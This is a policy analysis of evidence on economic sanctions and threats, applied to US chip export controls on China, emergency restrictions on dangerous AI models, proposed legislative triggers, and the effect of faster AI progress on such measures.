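Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that researchers had long underrated sanctions because they mostly studied the ones that governments imposed. Because sanctions hurt both sides, a target that would eventually give in has good reason to do so as soon as it hears a believable threat. The cases where sanctions are imposed therefore tend to involve stubborn targets. In the main dataset then in use, only five of 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

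Drezner studied 195 American disputes over trade barriers, labor standards and environmental rules, in which the law required officials to make their threats openly. In 69% of the cases, the United States never carried out its threat. A case counted as a success only if the other government kept its promises, for example by enforcing a new law as well as passing it.

| Dispute | Cases | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
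|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labor standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results for each type of dispute are less certain. The difference for trade narrowly missed even a loose test of statistical significance, and the United States imposed sanctions in only seven of the labor cases. In many of the environmental cases, the target changed course within days of the sanctions, apparently because it had thought the threat was a bluff.

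A larger dataset gives a smaller difference. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases worldwide. Governments threatened sanctions without imposing them in 567 cases and imposed them in 845. If negotiated settlements count as successes, threats alone succeeded in 262 cases (46%) and imposed sanctions in 314 (37%). Both percentages may be too low because they count 388 cases with an unknown or unfinished outcome as failures. Statistical tests on these data have also given the bargaining theory little support, especially for what happens once sanctions are in place.

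Neither dataset proves that threatening works better than acting. The targets most willing to concede may have done so when threatened, as Drezner's theory predicts. But governments do get concessions before they restrict anything, so the time between a threat and a restriction can be useful if the target knows what to do to avoid the restriction.

### Sudden and gradual sanctions

Many researchers advise governments that impose sanctions to do so all at once. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, summarized the academic advice as aiming for major, immediate damage to the target's economy. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, argues that gradual escalation can make the government imposing the sanctions look uncommitted and gives the target time to find substitutes. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations introduced sanctions gradually and exempted oil,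 the product Italy needed most. Italy responded by trying to become self-sufficient, and the League's members later gave up the sanctions.

*Conclusions and Policy Recommendations*, part of the best-known study of sanctions (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007), describes a similar American failure. In 1988 the Reagan administration tried to force Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, from power. It added sanctions step by step, then weakened them with exemptions to protect Panama's economy. Noriega stayed in power until the United States invaded.

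Such cases can't separate the effect of going slowly from the reasons for going slowly. Governments tend to escalate gradually when they have conflicting interests or doubt that the goal is worth the cost, and those governments would probably have applied sudden sanctions half-heartedly too. In Panama, the exemptions may have weakened the sanctions more than the slow start did. The advice to act suddenly is sensible for goods that a target can stockpile, but the historical evidence for it as a general rule is weak.

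Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 episodes and counted 34% as at least partial successes. According to Drezner, the political scientist Robert Pape had recounted the cases in an earlier edition and accepted only 5% as successes. Part of the disagreement is over how much credit sanctions deserve when a government also used military force. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that both supporters and skeptics of sanctions cite the Hufbauer study.

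These success rates mostly measure whether a target reversed something it was already doing. Deterrence is harder to measure because a government that never starts a weapons program leaves no case to count. Petrescu's 2007 statistical study of deterrence, cited by Hufbauer and colleagues, found that sanctioning one side in a military conflict made that country, and others in a similar position, modestly less likely to enter new conflicts during the next five years. A December 2019 CNAS report also concluded that sanctions often have more potential to deter unwanted actions than to reverse them.

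### How far the evidence applies to AI

The evidence applies poorly to China because American chip controls come with no clear demand that China could meet. In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner compares them to the Cold War embargo on technology for the Soviet Union, which also came without a real demand. Iacoviello sees little prospect that the United States will lift its controls on advanced chipmaking technology, whatever China does. Keeping the controls in place regardless may be a good way to limit China's computing power, but it gives a Chinese laboratory no reward for holding back a dangerous model.

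Hostile countries also give in less often. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that targets concede less if they expect frequent conflict with the country threatening them, since one concession may invite more demands. Hufbauer and colleagues report that efforts to win modest policy changes succeeded in 50% of cases between countries on cordial terms, 68% between countries on neutral terms and only 13% between antagonists. Efforts to weaken another country's military succeeded in 31% of cases. China would probably treat leading AI models as a military matter, so the disputes over fishing rules and trade barriers that Drezner discusses are a poor guide to how it would react.

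An American developer is much more like the targets in Drezner's data. It depends heavily on the country making the threat, it doesn't expect decades of conflict with its own government, and officials can give it a specific demand, such as repairing a safeguard. Anthropic met enough of the government's demands in June 2026 to get its models back within three weeks. But successful threats are hard to verify, whether the target is a company or a country. The White House and a source close to Anthropic disagree about whether a threat of export controls made the company cut off a South Korean firm.

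Sanctions seem to work better when allies join them. In the data from Morgan and colleagues, sanctions by several countries made the target give way in 51% of cases, against 31% for sanctions by one country. Countries may find it easier to act together when the target is already weak or isolated, which would explain some of the difference. But PoliSciData's *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages* describes a study that tested many combinations of explanations and found that severe costs and the involvement of international institutions predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions. For AI chips, an American threat backed by Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would meet both conditions better than an American threat alone.

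### Restrictions that the United States reversed

The target of a threatened restriction judges the threat partly by whether earlier ones were carried out. Since 2025, the United States has loosened or postponed several restrictions on China soon after announcing them.

The US government imposed a license requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip on 9 April 2025, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely (Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). About three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

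Undoing the restriction took longer than imposing it. Capital Brief quotes a filing in which Nvidia said it had received licenses in August but hadn't yet shipped anything under them. Officials expected 15% of the revenue, though they had published no rule requiring it. Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers that quarter and left them out of its next forecast, according to Fortune (2025). China's government had begun questioning whether the chip was safe to buy.

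President Trump then announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized the change on 15 January 2026, nine months after the H20 restriction. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

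Under the rule, an exporter can send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. It must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before they leave the country. These conditions limit how much computing power China can gain, but none of them depends on what Chinese models can do. If a Chinese laboratory released a dangerous model, officials could refuse its next application, but the rule wouldn't require them to.

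The January rule also had less immediate effect than either side expected. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. Ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any by May, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

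Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A Chinese company that based its plans on American policy in either 2025 or early 2026 would have expected the wrong number of chips.

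### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule is a better test of credibility because BIS had written into law that the rule would return. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 because a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule automatically restricted any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) also provided for the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 without further action by officials.

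On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that this led companies to assume the Affiliates Rule would stay suspended, without official confirmation. BIS published the extension on 9 November, the day before the rule was due to take effect again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). By 10 January the suspension will have lasted 14 months, about ten times as long as the rule was in force.

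BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects it to the truce, in which China suspended restrictions on rare earths. Someone who favors bargaining could call this a success, since the United States got something valuable in exchange for giving up a restriction. Targets also need to believe that relief is possible, or they have no reason to cooperate.

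But China won relief by threatening to withhold rare earths, without having to show that the subsidiaries had become less risky. Other governments could reasonably conclude that their best protection against an American restriction is control over something the United States can't do without. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) expects the timing of the rule's return to depend as much on trade diplomacy as on export policy.

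In November 2026, however, the United States tightened its controls by restricting rented computing power and blacklisting Megaspeed. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that renting abroad supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. It also quotes the historian Chris Miller, who thinks that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make a big difference. Existing renters have until February to comply, so nobody knows yet how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

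From this record, a Chinese laboratory would probably expect frequent new American restrictions, many of which won't last. In the model, that means a high probability and a short duration, which removes most of the deterrent for a laboratory willing to wait. The United States therefore gets little influence over what Chinese laboratories release. They still have good reason to stockpile and to buy Chinese chips, because they can't predict which restrictions will last.

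### The case for acting in stages

Officials often have to decide before they know whether an alarm is real. Suppose a first test suggests that the model from Larkfield, the invented developer, can shut down power grids, and a repeat test will take two weeks. Cutting off all foreign customers for that time would cost $100 million in lost business and disruption. Cutting off only the unvetted ones would cost $20 million and remove 80% of the danger. If the ability is real and officials do nothing, there is a 2% chance that someone will use it during the two weeks to cause $100 billion of damage.

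The table shows the total expected cost of each choice, including the cost of the restriction and any remaining danger.

| Chance that the alarm is real | Wait for the repeat test | Cut off unvetted customers | Cut off everyone abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $24 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $220 million | $100 million |

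With these numbers, officials should wait if the chance is below 1.25%, choose the partial restriction if it is between 1.25% and 20%, and cut off everyone if it is above 20%. If the possible damage were $10 billion instead, waiting would be best up to 12.5%, and cutting off everyone would never be worth the extra cost.

The answer depends heavily on the estimated damage, which is likely to be the number officials know least well. A middle option is valuable even without an exact figure, because otherwise officials facing a 10% chance that the danger is real would have to either ignore the warning or impose a shutdown that would be unnecessary nine times out of ten.

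Repeated false alarms can discourage people from reporting problems, and officials may start to ignore warnings. The table does not include these harms. A staged response also gives the company time to propose a repair before the next step. As with threatened sanctions, this works best if officials have told the company what would satisfy them.

Staging restrictions is a bad idea when the first stage only gives buyers warning of the second. If a government restricts its best chips this month and says it may restrict the next tier in the spring, buyers will order as much of the next tier as they can. Staging also doesn't work when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because officials can't withdraw published weights if a repeat test confirms the danger.

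In those cases, it makes more sense to stop everything briefly and then relax the restriction in stages. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it cut off the two Anthropic models at once, then restored access first to approved organizations and later to the general public. A 30-day freeze on chip exports could work the same way. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia could probably sell most of the delayed chips later or to other customers. A false alarm would therefore cost it much less than losing those sales permanently.

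A freeze like this is useful only if it is short and hard to extend without new evidence. Otherwise officials may find it easier to leave a mistaken restriction in place than to admit the mistake.

### Triggers and conditions for relief

Several proposals would set in advance what triggers a restriction, who imposes it and how it ends. They differ mainly in whether checks happen before or after the restriction takes effect.

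Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording wasn't precise enough.

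A court would give the developer a neutral judge and a chance to see the evidence, which Anthropic says it didn't get in June. A judge's ruling might also last longer than an official's letter. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet with a test result, because a test may establish that a model can break into hospital networks but rarely shows that anyone is about to use it that way. If a judge took seven weeks, as in the TikTok case, the model could be available to attackers that whole time.

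Federal judges can act faster than that, issuing temporary restraining orders within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side. An order issued without that hearing normally expires after 14 days and can be extended once for the same length. Congress could use a similar design for AI, with a lower standard of proof for the first two weeks and Anthropic's higher standard for anything longer.

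Michael McCaul's bill would let BIS act first by letter, then give it 60 days to publish the letter or write a regulation. This preserves the speed of the June order and sets a deadline for explaining the action. Sixty days is still a long time for a company that has lost its main product, and the bill wouldn't require BIS to say what the company must do to get it back. A statutory shutdown process would need to require BIS to state those terms and have someone outside the Commerce Department judge whether the company has met them.

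Chip controls can also be conditional. Burga's proposal to reward buyers of chips that verify their location and the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline for allies both specify how the target can avoid a restriction, unlike the general American chip controls on China, but neither is triggered by the appearance of a dangerous model. A government could link controls to dangerous models by, for example, allowing H200 sales to a laboratory only while it lets outside testers examine its models before release.

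International agreements can make triggers harder to ignore. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participating country could complain that Iran was breaking its promises. United Nations sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections.

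The affiliates rule was also supposed to return automatically, but BIS could postpone it by publishing another rule. In the Iran deal, nobody who wanted to postpone the sanctions could do so alone. An automatic trigger is more credible if the people under pressure to cancel it can't. Such a trigger doesn't guarantee success, since Iran didn't make the concessions the three governments wanted during those 30 days.

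An AI treaty with a trigger like this would need something everyone can verify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, has proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used in training and track AI chips to check compliance. Computation is easier to measure than danger, and inspectors could catch a forbidden training run before it produced a model. However, the limit would also stop many harmless models.

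### What faster AI progress changes

METR, an independent AI evaluator, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

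At that pace, a delay of one month allows as much progress as two months did before. The effect on containment depends on who else speeds up. If open developers also became twice as fast, they would match the best closed models at hacking in about three months instead of six, and the 38 days that Larkfield's letter took would be more than two-fifths of that time. But open developers have fewer chips and can't use Anthropic's unreleased models for their own research. If they don't speed up, the gap will widen and a restriction on a closed model will remain useful for longer.

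Faster progress may also make laboratories less patient. A laboratory that expects the next year to decide who leads will care little about losing chips after that. At a discount rate of 2 per year, delaying a cutoff from three months away to twelve leaves 22% of its deterrent effect, compared with 47% at a rate of 1. Officials therefore have less time to make a cutoff certain, although certainty still matters.

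Thresholds also become outdated faster. A list of dangerous abilities that officials write in January might describe an ordinary model by July, so a law that fixes the list could soon trigger constant false alarms. Putting the procedure into law and letting testers update the thresholds would be safer. Testers would need good information from developers, which may be hard to get. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

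Officials can save the most time on steps that don't depend on a particular model, such as deciding who may order a two-week restriction, vetting the customers who would keep access and choosing who judges the repair. A repeat test will still take two weeks, and models now improve as much in two weeks as they used to in four. That makes a short restriction during the test more attractive than it was in 2025, provided it ends automatically if the test finds nothing.
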